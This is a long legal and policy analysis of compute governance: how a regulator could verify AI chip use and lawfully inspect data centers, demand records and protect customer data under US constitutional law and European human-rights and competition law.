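Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the second project, which uses two eight-chip H100 servers at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how they are used and which model is loaded. The institute will try to break it using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The planned attacks include faking power readings and swapping the memory that holds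 the server's built-in software.

One of the project's targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. A 10% error could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with 10,000 H100s. Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved how to scale the system to 100,000. It also cites a progress review by Amodo, which gives a rating of "not on track" to the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits. Both companies would benefit from more spending on this technology, so they have a reason to stress the gaps, but outside researchers broadly agree. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verifying what data centers do is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

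Until then, a regulator that doubts an operator's account has blunter options. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists two for states that do not trust the monitoring: full access to every job on the chips, or switching the chips off. Full access would be more practical within one country than between rival countries, but it would expose the operator's secrets and its customers' data to officials.

Most alarms will probably come from software faults and paperwork errors. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the two sides agree in advance how an investigation will escalate, and that they keep investigating until they can attribute the problem to an error or to deliberate cheating. At the example site, inspectors might start with a pass-or-fail result from the trusted cluster, then ask for one hall's logs, and demand the code and weights only if those logs didn't explain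 a large job.

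## Warrants and inspections of business premises

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Courts generally treat a search of private property as unreasonable unless the owner consents or a judge has issued a warrant. A visit to check a data center's chips against the register would be an administrative search, whose purpose is to check compliance with regulations rather than to find evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court has allowed some administrative searches without a warrant, and a chip law would have to fit the rules the Court developed in cases about warehouses, gun shops and junkyards.

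### A warrant without suspicion

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a ground-floor tenant, Roland Camara, was living in space that the building's permit did not allow to be used as housing. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that he had a right to insist on a warrant. Without one, an occupant cannot tell whether the inspector has authority to enter or how far the search may go, and can challenge the inspector only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

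The Court also made this warrant much easier to get than a criminal one. Police looking for stolen goods must show probable cause to believe that the goods are in a particular building. A housing inspector only has to show that the visit follows reasonable standards for inspecting the area, based on factors such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood. Lawyers often call this an area warrant. The drug inspection warrant follows the same principle.

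On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). A Seattle fire inspector had asked to enter a locked warehouse during a citywide check. The owner refused and received a suspended $100 fine. The Court reversed the conviction but added that inspectors may reasonably enter businesses in many more situations than homes. It left open whether a license could depend on an inspection before the business opens.

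Justice Clark, dissenting in both cases, predicted that many people would refuse entry. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 calls, or about one in six. Refusals at that rate would seriously burden a city that inspects tens of thousands of homes. They would matter much less to a chip regulator with, for example, 500 large sites, because it could get a warrant for every visit.

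### Liquor, guns and mines

The U.S. Supreme Court soon made exceptions for particular trades. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents suspected a New York caterer of violating liquor tax law. The company's president refused to open a locked storeroom, so an agent broke the lock. The justices agreed that Congress could authorize liquor inspections without a warrant, because governments had closely supervised the trade since before the Constitution. But the caterer won because Congress had set a $500 fine for refusing entry and had not authorized agents to break in.

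The chief justice objected that a dealer hiding a large illegal stock would rather pay $500, the price of four or five cases of spirits, than let inspectors find it. A chip law could have the same flaw if its penalty for refusing an inspection were the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act, because a company in the middle of a prohibited training run would pay it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Biswell* (1972) then upheld a warrantless inspection of a gun dealer. A Treasury agent had shown a licensed pawnshop operator the law that allowed the inspection and asked him to open a locked storeroom. The dealer opened it, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles that the dealer was not licensed to have. Gun dealing did not have liquor's long history of regulation, but the Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspections come with it. Justice White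 also explained why surprise mattered more than it had in the Seattle case. Building code violations are hard to conceal or correct quickly, so inspectors lose little by waiting for a warrant, whereas gun inspections have to be unannounced and possibly frequent to be effective. A prohibited training job is more like the rifles, since a data center operator can stop it in minutes.

The government then tried to apply the exception to almost every employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant, and the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to admit an inspector. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court required a warrant or its equivalent. The Court reasoned that the exceptions for liquor and guns depended on the unusual circumstances of those trades, and that ordinary businesses did not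 consent to warrantless inspections by hiring workers. The safety agency could still get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral information, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often each should be inspected. It could also apply for the warrant without telling the owner.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed federal inspectors to enter mines without a warrant, ruling against the president of a Wisconsin quarry company who had demanded one. Federal law required inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The Court noted that Congress knew mining was among the most dangerous industries, and that the law set out how often inspectors would come and which standards they would check. If an owner refused entry, inspectors could not force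 their way in, and the government had to ask a court for an order.

The quarry company also argued that stone quarries did not have a long history of regulation. The Court answered that relying on history alone would be absurd, because the government could then never inspect a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. This passage may be the most helpful in any of these cases for a government that wants to inspect data centers, but later courts do not have to follow it because it is only a remark about a hypothetical case.

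### The three conditions of *New York v. Burger*

In November 1982 five plainclothes police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard where Joseph Burger took cars apart and sold the parts. He had neither the license nor the record book that New York law required. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked the numbers on a police computer and found that some of the cars and parts were stolen. An inspector who compared chips' serial numbers with a register would be doing nearly the same thing.

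The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the inspection and set three conditions for searching a closely regulated business without a warrant:

- The government must have a substantial interest behind its regulation of the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make that regulation work.
- The law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' choice of time, place and scope.

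A court applies these conditions only after deciding that the industry is closely regulated. New York's rules for car dismantlers were fairly recent, but the justices treated the business as a new branch of the trade in junk and secondhand goods, which the state had regulated for many years. They also accepted that an inspection scheme and the criminal law may have the same ultimate aim, in this case fighting car theft. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in 1992. Such a ruling can restrict state inspectors but not federal ones.

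### Hotels and the right to a review first

Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the register on demand, by five votes to four. The majority said the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries. Constitutional Law Reporter's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* lists them as firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. The majority found that running a hotel did not pose a comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" and that most of the rules that applied to hotels also applied to many other businesses (U.S. Supreme Court, 2015).

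For businesses outside the exception, the Court required an opportunity for "precompliance review," which means the owner can ask a neutral decision maker, such as a judge, to examine the demand before being punished for refusing it. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that an administrative subpoena, a written demand that the owner can challenge, is enough. An officer who reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register may seize it until the challenge is settled. The Court also allowed police to make surprise inspections if they first obtain a warrant.

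Seizing a paper register protects the evidence in it, but guarding a data center's door would not stop someone from deleting its job logs remotely. A chip law should therefore require operators to send copies or hashes of their logs to a separate body as jobs run, so that waiting a few days for a judge's review would do little harm.

Google filed a brief in the hotel case arguing that the exception for closely regulated industries did not apply. The company is one of the largest owners of AI chips, so a regulator should expect well-funded opposition to any claim that the exception covers data centers.

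### Lower courts since *Patel*

Lower courts have recognized closely regulated industries beyond the four the Supreme Court has identified. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that California's massage industry was closely regulated. *Vondra v. City of Billings* reached the same result for massage therapy in Montana, where regulation was also long-standing.

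The federal appeals court in Boston went further in November 2025 by allowing continuous monitoring. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry trackers that report their location whenever the boats are in the water. The court upheld the rule as an administrative search, according to ELR's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the case on October 5, 2026. That leaves the ruling in place for about 1,200 Maine fishermen, but it does not mean the justices agreed with it.

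A chip regulator could cite the lobster case to support permanent power sensors or network taps, which, like the boat trackers in that case, record a business's activity continuously. The conservative Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief supporting the fishermen, argues that the junkyard decision covers inspections with a beginning and an end, not surveillance. That reading is reasonable, since the decision concerned one visit to a junkyard. A network tap could also capture customers' data, whereas a tracker reveals only a boat's location.

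Other courts have moved the opposite way. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit revived a challenge to Kansas's warrantless inspections of dog kennels, which a lower court had dismissed, and sent the case back to determine whether kennels were closely regulated. According to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the trial court then found that 34 years of regulation was not enough history and noted that only nine other states had similar inspections. The case for warrantless inspections of AI data centers would be much weaker on both counts, since no state has inspected them for prohibited training for even one year.

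Even liquor inspections are open to challenge. Libation Law Blog's *The Fourth Amendment Walks Into a Bar* (2026) describes a Michigan case in which the court accepted the state's interest in regulating liquor but found no adequate explanation of why inspectors needed to enter without a warrant when they could issue subpoenas. The court also found that the rules on location and hours left inspectors too free to decide when to come, how often, and what to search. In a separate case in February 2026, a divided federal appeals panel let a lawsuit continue over a liquor inspection allegedly used to investigate a different crime.

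Business groups want the Supreme Court's exceptions read narrowly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026), a brief filed in July with the federal appeals court in New York, argues that the trial judge interpreted "closely regulated industry" too broadly and that a search is reasonable only if it is connected to the government's stated interest.

### Whether data centers would qualify

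If Congress had banned certain training because it could lead to mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI, a government defending inspections without a warrant would first argue that this risk to the public is far greater than any a junkyard poses. It would quote the remark about nuclear power to answer the objection that AI is new. It would also point to a detailed licensing law, with registered chips, usage reports and a permit for each large training run, and argue that every operator who took a license knew what to expect, as the pawnbroker did. It could also describe AI data centers as a new branch of telecommunications or of the trade in export-controlled technology, although that comparison is weaker than the one between car dismantlers and other junk dealers.

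Operators would reply that a new law cannot give an industry the history of close regulation that would justify inspections without a warrant. If a statute passed in 2027 could make an industry closely regulated in 2028, Congress could remove the warrant requirement from any business by regulating it heavily, which the Court refused to allow for workplaces in general. Operators would also say that, unlike guns, most AI chips are used for harmless work such as answering questions, translation, fraud detection and medical image analysis, and that only a few prohibited jobs are dangerous. The Court has not recognized another closely regulated industry since 1987.

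Whether inspections without a warrant meet the necessity condition depends on what inspectors are checking. Hiding 1,000 H100s takes much longer than stopping a job, because it means disconnecting 125 servers and loading them onto trucks. Surprise therefore matters more for checking jobs than for counting chips. The government's case for inspecting without a warrant would also be weaker if chips kept tamper-proof records of their work, as Shavit proposed, because the evidence would still be there a week later and inspectors could more easily wait for a judge.

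Congress could meet the condition that the law be an adequate substitute for a warrant mostly through careful drafting. The law could fix the number of routine visits, require that their dates be chosen by lottery, and list the rooms, equipment and records that inspectors may examine. That list should exclude the contents of customers' files. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that forcing cloud companies to give the government access to encrypted customer data may be an unconstitutional search, but that requiring reports of processing power and training time is legally much safer.

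A carefully written licensing law limited to sites with thousands of AI chips would have a reasonable chance in court, mainly because judges would hesitate to block inspections that Congress considered necessary to prevent a catastrophe. But the recent cases make the outcome uncertain. A lower registration threshold would reduce the law's chances, since a law that let inspectors enter every university laboratory or animation studio with 16 H100s would look much more like the workplace safety law that the Court rejected.

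### Three ways to write the inspection power

| Design | Basis for entry | Risk in court | Surprise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless entry | The statute alone | High, unless data centers count as closely regulated | None |
| Area warrant | A judge approves a visit chosen under a neutral plan | Low | Little, if the judge acts before the operator knows |
| License consent | The operator agrees to inspections in order to get a license | Moderate to high | None at licensed sites, but no access to unlicensed ones |

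Area warrants are the safest option in court because the Supreme Court has approved them repeatedly since 1967. They give up much of the element of surprise only if inspectors must be refused entry before seeking a warrant. In *Camara*, the Court suggested that inspectors of homes should wait for a refusal, but in the Seattle case it recognized that surprise may be crucial at businesses and did not rule out getting the warrant beforehand. A chip law should say explicitly that inspectors may get a warrant before their first visit and that the application stays secret until they arrive.

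A neutral plan does not have to be predictable. Suppose the plan gives every site of 1,000 or more H100s a fixed number of visits a year, each on a day drawn at random. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 H100s 29 days, so the chance that at least one of k visits falls during the run is:

1 − (1 − 29/365)^k

Four visits a year give a 28% chance, and twelve give 63%. A lottery also addresses the complaint in the Michigan liquor case, because inspectors no longer choose when to come. The regulator would need a second kind of warrant for sites where power readings or a whistleblower pointed to a violation, and the law already allows warrants based on specific evidence.

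A training ban that carries prison sentences makes every inspection look somewhat like a criminal search, and judges disagree about what searches an administrative warrant can authorize. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* describes a judge's refusal to approve one for an immigration search at a workplace, although the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had accepted such a warrant in 1981. Once officials are building a criminal case against a particular company, they should ask for an ordinary search warrant. They could often show probable cause with logs and power readings.

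The government cannot always require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permit, particularly when they cannot stay in business without it. This complicates what looks like the simplest design, which treats a company's acceptance of a license as consent to inspections and lets companies that object decline to apply. Kansas treated a kennel owner's acceptance of a license as consent to searches, and required owners to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. An appeals court revived the claim that this was an unconstitutional condition, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, but rejected a separate claim that the 30-minute rule violated the right to travel.

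Consent also binds only the person who gives it. In San Francisco, the building manager had let the inspectors into the public areas, but the city did not argue that this allowed them into Camara's rooms. The landlord of a shared data center probably could not consent to a search of tenants' locked server cages, so each tenant with enough chips would need its own license. Consent to an inspection before the site opens is the easiest to defend, and the Court did not question such inspections in the Seattle case. The floor plan is also easiest to check then.

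Congress could combine these powers by requiring an inspection before a license takes effect, authorizing area warrants for later visits, and allowing immediate entry without a warrant in emergencies. *Camara* did not rule out warrantless inspections in emergencies, citing earlier decisions on spoiled food and quarantines. Strong evidence that a prohibited training run was hours from finishing might qualify as an emergency, but a routine check would not.

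Congress could also authorize warrantless entry and provide for area warrants if courts struck it down. Evidence from inspections made before such a ruling might still be admissible. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence that police had found while relying in good faith on an inspection law that a court later held unconstitutional. But litigation could halt inspections for months, and 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

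### Observing a building from outside

Officials can learn some things about a data center without a warrant. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the company had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan. Without seeking a warrant, the agency hired a photographer, who flew over the plant in public airspace with a precision mapping camera. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was not a search, although enlargements of the photographs could show wires half an inch thick.

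The Court suggested that the government might need a warrant to use surveillance equipment the public generally cannot get, such as satellite technology. That caution matters less now that anyone can buy detailed satellite images. A regulator could almost certainly use aerial or satellite photographs to count the cooling units and transformers outside a data center without a warrant.

The law on measuring heat from outside a building is less certain. Federal agents in Oregon suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps, so they used a thermal camera from a car on the street and found that part of his home was unusually hot. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court ruled, again by five to four, that this was a search and presumptively required a warrant. The majority relied on the facts that the public did not generally use such cameras and that the building was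 a home. It distinguished the chemical plant case partly because an industrial site does not have the same privacy as a home.

Taking thermal images of a commercial data center without a warrant is probably lawful, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question. Sixteen H100s in a house would use about as much electricity as 16 average American homes, and nearly all of it would become heat, so a thermal camera might find them easily. But using one without a warrant would be almost exactly what agents did in Kyllo v. United States, where the Court held that thermal imaging of a home was a search that presumptively required a warrant.

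Clamping a sensor onto a company's power cable would also be legally riskier than photographing its roof. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car to follow its movements was a search, because the police had physically intruded on private property. A regulator should get consent or a warrant before installing such a sensor, or rely on the doctrine that Maine used for its lobster boats.

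### Business premises in Europe

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member state, protects private life, the home and correspondence. In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Article 8 can also protect a company's offices. The case concerned searches in November 1985, when French competition officials investigating road builders searched 56 companies at the same time and took several thousand documents. A 1945 law let them do this without a judge's approval. The court accepted that governments may have more freedom to search businesses than homes, but it found that France had violated Article 8 because the officials could decide for themselves how many searches to make, how long they would last and how far they would go.

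The ruling did not require a judge's prior approval in every case. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), which concerned a competition inspection at a bakery company, the Court explained that effective review by a judge afterwards can make up for the lack of a warrant. The Czech Republic lost because its courts had not provided that review. This gives a European regulator a way to keep inspections a complete surprise, which an American regulator might not have. The company would still have to be able to challenge the need for the inspection, its length and its scope.

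The European Commission uses this approach in its competition inspections. Under a 2003 regulation, its officials can arrive unannounced, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the Commission has ordered the inspection by formal decision, the company must submit, and the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its yearly turnover for obstruction. In 2008, the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million for a seal broken during an inspection. A penalty on that scale would solve the problem of the $500 fine in the liquor case.

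Commission inspectors cannot force their way in by themselves. If a company resists, national police help them, and some countries require a judge's approval first. The judge checks whether the Commission's decision is genuine and whether the use of force would be arbitrary or excessive, but only EU courts can decide whether the inspection is necessary. Searching a director's home always requires a national judge's approval in advance.

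Those courts enforce limits on scope. During a 2011 inspection of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, Commission officials found documents about a suspected violation that the inspection order did not cover. The Commission had told them about that suspicion beforehand. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the two inspections that followed, though it confirmed that the Commission had not needed a judge's warrant in advance. If inspectors entered a data center to count AI chips but had secret instructions to look for something else, any follow-up inspections would risk being annulled too.

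The Commission can carry out competition inspections only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so they are an incomplete model for a chip regulator. Routine visits to operators who are not under suspicion would need a separate legal basis, which the AI Act does not provide. Europe's cybersecurity rules are a closer model because they allow random checks without prior suspicion. A European law against prohibited training could combine such checks with the Commission's power to seal rooms and impose large fines, as long as companies could challenge each inspection in court afterwards.

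## Compelled records, self-incrimination and customer data

A chip regulator would learn more from filings than from site visits. Companies would have to create, keep and hand over records, even when the records reveal a crime. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody can be forced to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, but the Supreme Court has let the government demand many business records.

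### Records that the law requires

In September 1944, wartime price officials subpoenaed a month of sales records from a fruit and produce wholesaler named Shapiro. He handed them over but claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. A court then convicted him of tie-in sales, which means making customers buy one product to get another. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. It ruled that the privilege protects private papers but not records that a valid regulation requires a business to keep, a rule known as the required-records doctrine.

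The price agency had warned Congress that, without such a rule, traders could break the law safely by keeping no records. A data center operator could do the same by deleting its job logs. The Court said the government's power had limits but did not define them closely. It found this rule within them because Congress could lawfully control prices and the records were clearly relevant to doing so. Shapiro also needed a license to trade, and the regulation asked for records "of the same kind as he has customarily kept." A chip law that licensed operators and demanded invoices, inventories and job logs would be similar. The doctrine fits less well with records that would exist only for the regulator, such as the hashes of model weights that Shavit proposed.

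Banks have to report on their customers as well as themselves. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them keep copies of checks and report large cash transactions, which the Treasury defined as those over $10,000. Opponents argued that a bank keeping records on government orders acts as a government agent and so "seizes" its customers' records. In *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping rules and both the foreign and domestic reporting requirements. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting would raise harder questions, because payments can reveal a person's beliefs and associations. Cloud operators could fairly raise the same concern about a duty to report every customer.

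### When registration is a confession

In January 1968 the Supreme Court decided three cases about government forms that could incriminate the people who filled them in. Federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a $50 tax. Nearly every state outlawed most gambling, and tax officials gave prosecutors lists of the people who had paid. In *Marchetti v. United States*, the Court held that a gambler who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination could not be convicted for failing to register or pay. *Grosso v. United States* extended this to a tax on bets. It also restated the conditions under which the privilege does not protect records the government requires people to keep: the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the business must customarily keep such records, and the records must have some public character.

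In the third case, *Haynes v. United States*, prosecutors had charged Haynes with knowingly possessing an unregistered firearm. At the time, the registration requirement applied mainly to people who had obtained a weapon without following the rules for making or transferring it, so registering meant admitting a crime.

Congress redesigned the register later that year. Makers, importers and sellers now had to register each weapon, and a person who already held an unregistered one could not register it. The new law also barred prosecutors from using a person's filing, directly or indirectly, as evidence of a crime committed before or at the time of filing, although they could still prosecute false statements. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades, the Court upheld the new law and refused to extend the privilege to crimes that the owner might commit later.

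Suppose one person owns 100 H100s and has just used them for a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A form that asks every owner for a name, an address and the number of chips probably does not violate this owner's privilege, since owning chips is legal and most people who file will have done nothing wrong. The Court ruled in 1927 that a bootlegger still had to file a tax return, though he might be allowed to refuse to answer particular questions on it. Asking whether the chips had ever carried out a run above the limit, or requiring only the owners of chips used in banned runs to register, would be much closer to *Marchetti*.

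Late registration is harder because, if holding unregistered chips becomes a crime after the deadline, anyone who files late confesses to it, as Haynes would have done by registering. The regulator wants these people in particular to come forward, because it doesn't know about their chips.

### Companies and the people who run them

Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. In 1911, the Supreme Court held that a company president had to hand over the company's books even if his own entries in them revealed his crime. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied this rule to the only shareholder of two companies. He argued that producing the books would incriminate him by showing that they existed and that he had them. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that he held the books as the companies' agent and had to produce them, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury he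 had personally produced them.

The privilege against self-incrimination would rarely block a chip register, because companies own most large clusters. It matters for people who own chips in their own name, and a lower registration threshold would bring more of them onto the register.

*Braswell* covers documents but not spoken answers, so an engineer whom inspectors question about a secret training run can still refuse to give answers that would be personally incriminating. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court let a union official refuse to say where missing records were, even though he would have had to produce them if he had them. A company that must answer written questions has to appoint someone who can do so without self-incrimination, so it must answer even if an executive refuses to.

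European companies have somewhat more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that competition officials may demand facts and existing documents from a company but may not make it admit a violation. European regulators could therefore require usage reports to state how many chip-hours a job used, but asking whether the job was illegal would be legally risky.

### What cloud customers can keep private

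Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this to a bank customer's checks and deposit slips. According to the summary of the case in Tax Notes, it made no difference that the law had required the bank to keep these records. Three years later the Court reached the same result for the telephone numbers a person dials.

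*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been. Such records reveal far more about a person's life than bank records do, and people can hardly avoid creating them.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were near the building. The data came from an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that users had chosen to share this data and that two hours of it was too little to count as a search. The Court rejected both arguments but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. It also compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which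 users reasonably regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers.

AI customers store code, training data and model weights on a cloud company's machines. These files are much more like a customer's own documents than like bank records, so a regulator should expect to need a warrant to read them. The customer's name, payments and chip-hours are more like bank records. Power and network readings fall somewhere in between, but they describe the operator's own equipment, and a company's training job reveals little about anyone's private life. Courts have not settled which of these records require a warrant. The lawyer William Fallon points to a 2025 ruling in which Pennsylvania's highest court found that users generally had no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

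Congress has also protected some records that the Constitution may not protect. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without consent or legal process. Companies that rent out AI chips fit that description well. The government can obtain a customer's name, payment method, length of service and type of service with a subpoena. It needs a court order based on specific facts for most other records, and usually needs a warrant for the contents of files. A routine report to the government that combined billing data with a classifier's label for each job would therefore conflict with the Act unless Congress made an exception.

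States cannot make that exception. In 2014 a federal appeals court blocked a Puerto Rico law that required phone companies to supply names for a government register of prepaid phone users, because the law conflicted with the Act.

### Monthly reports on every customer

Cloud operators can also object on their own behalf. To find illegal rentals, New York City passed a law in 2018 that required home-rental websites to report every short-term rental each month, including the host's name, address, phone number and rental income. Judge Engelmayer blocked the law in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), a month before it was due to take effect.

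The city argued that the data belonged to the hosts. The judge replied that a business has its own privacy interest in its customer records, partly because competitors could exploit them. So the third-party doctrine is a poor defense against an operator's complaint, even where it defeats a customer's complaint.

Engelmayer found two probable violations of the Fourth Amendment. The websites had no chance to contest a monthly demand before a neutral official, which the Supreme Court had required in the Los Angeles hotel case. The demand was also far too broad, since it would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in 2016, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts. Under the city's first reading of the penalty clause, refusing to report them could have cost Airbnb over $1 billion. The city had managed until then with 15 targeted subpoenas, so the judge doubted that it needed records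 of every booking.

A chip regulator would have a better argument than New York that it needs the reports. Neighbors notice an illegal hotel and complain, which gives officials a reason for a subpoena, but nobody outside a data center can see which customer is training a model. The reports would also cover far fewer customers if they began at rentals of hundreds of chips. But a high threshold would let a developer split a run among several clouds, and lowering it to prevent this would cover more innocent customers and make the law more like New York's. The decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

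The city and Airbnb settled in 2020. According to The Habitat Group, the new terms replaced monthly reports on all hosts with quarterly reports on a smaller group, such as hosts whose entire-home listings were booked for at least five nights in a quarter.

### Continuous location reports

The nearest precedent for requiring chips to report their location regularly is a case about tracking boats. A federal rule required charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry a device that sent their position to the government at least once an hour, even during private trips. The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the rule in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (Elrod, 2023).

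The court rejected the tracking rule mainly because Congress had not authorized it. Fisheries law let officials require equipment that helped enforce it, but captains already had to report each trip, and the government's lawyer could not name one false report. The device cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, while the typical owner earned about $26,000 a year. The agency had also failed to answer public comments that raised the Fourth Amendment. Elrod wrote that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment," but the court did not decide that point. It did find that charter fishing was not a closely regulated industry, even if commercial fishing might be. Two years later, the Boston court upheld tracking of lobster boats, which fish commercially.

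Chip tracking compares well with the Gulf rule on several points. A $3,000 device would add about 1% to the price of a server with eight H100s at $30,000 each. The government could also point to smuggling prosecutions as evidence that some companies lie about where chips are. And tracking a server bolted into a rack would not reveal anyone's movements. Tracking a powerful laptop, however, would show where its owner slept, worked and traveled, so *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* would be serious obstacles.

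Elrod's narrow definition of the industry could weaken the government's case. Even if courts accepted that giant AI data centers were closely regulated, they might treat universities or film studios with a few dozen chips as separate industries.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Usage reports would show how much computing a developer used and when, which could reveal an unannounced model to competitors. The Supreme Court considered similar secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency costly research on its pesticides, and the law let the agency use the data when evaluating competitors' products and publish some of it. The Court ruled that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them.

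The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because the law by then expressly allowed disclosure and the company still chose to apply for permits.

A chip owner might reply that using one's own computers is not a government benefit. The Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), distinguishing the sale of raisins from the sale of dangerous pesticides, which an earlier case had addressed. Neither case prevents a regulator from collecting trade secrets and keeping them confidential. Federal employees who leak trade secrets face up to a year in prison, but that penalty does little against hackers, for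 whom a list of every large AI cluster would be a valuable target.

The First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as from censorship. Courts usually allow laws that require companies to file factual reports on taxes, pollution and securities, so a demand for chip counts should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. Airbnb also complained that New York forced it to tell hosts they must consent to disclosure, but Judge Engelmayer was not inclined to accept that claim. A law that made developers publish their opinions about whether a model was dangerous would be easier to challenge.

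Reporting requirements that expose private associations need a stronger justification. California used to require charities to give the state the names of their major donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state collected the names from thousands of charities but rarely used them to start investigations. California had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms online. A political group that rented chips could make a similar complaint if its name went into a database that investigators did not use.

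### Drafting a law to meet these objections

| Objection | Clause in a chip law | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Registration confesses a crime | No use of a person's registration to prove earlier crimes | Prosecutors need other evidence |
| Late filing confesses a crime | A grace period, then a civil fine for those who come forward | Some owners will wait |
| Reports cover too many innocent customers | Names only above a set amount of computing | Small rentals are harder to connect |
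| No chance to contest a demand | A hearing before any penalty | A few days' delay |
| Federal law protects customer records | An express exception for listed billing and usage data | None, but only Congress can grant it |
| Tracking lacks authority | An explicit power to check the location of data center chips | Laptops and home computers stay outside |
| Reports reveal trade secrets | Confidentiality from the start, with listed exceptions | Less public scrutiny of the regulator |

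The limit on using disclosures in prosecutions needs the most careful wording. Shapiro argued that handing over his invoices entitled him to immunity under a clause in the price law. The Supreme Court refused to read the clause as a "gratuity to crime," but if a chip law were loosely written, every executive who signed a usage report could make the same argument. The protection should cover only individuals, only what they say when they register, and only crimes committed up to the date they register. Companies' usage reports should remain available as evidence.

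Even a narrow limit on using registration filings as evidence makes some prosecutions harder. If a person registers 100 H100s and is later charged with an earlier prohibited training run, prosecutors may have to prove that their evidence did not come from the filing. They could use electricity bills and the seller's records if they can show that officials obtained them independently. The regulator should therefore keep registration files separate from its criminal investigations.

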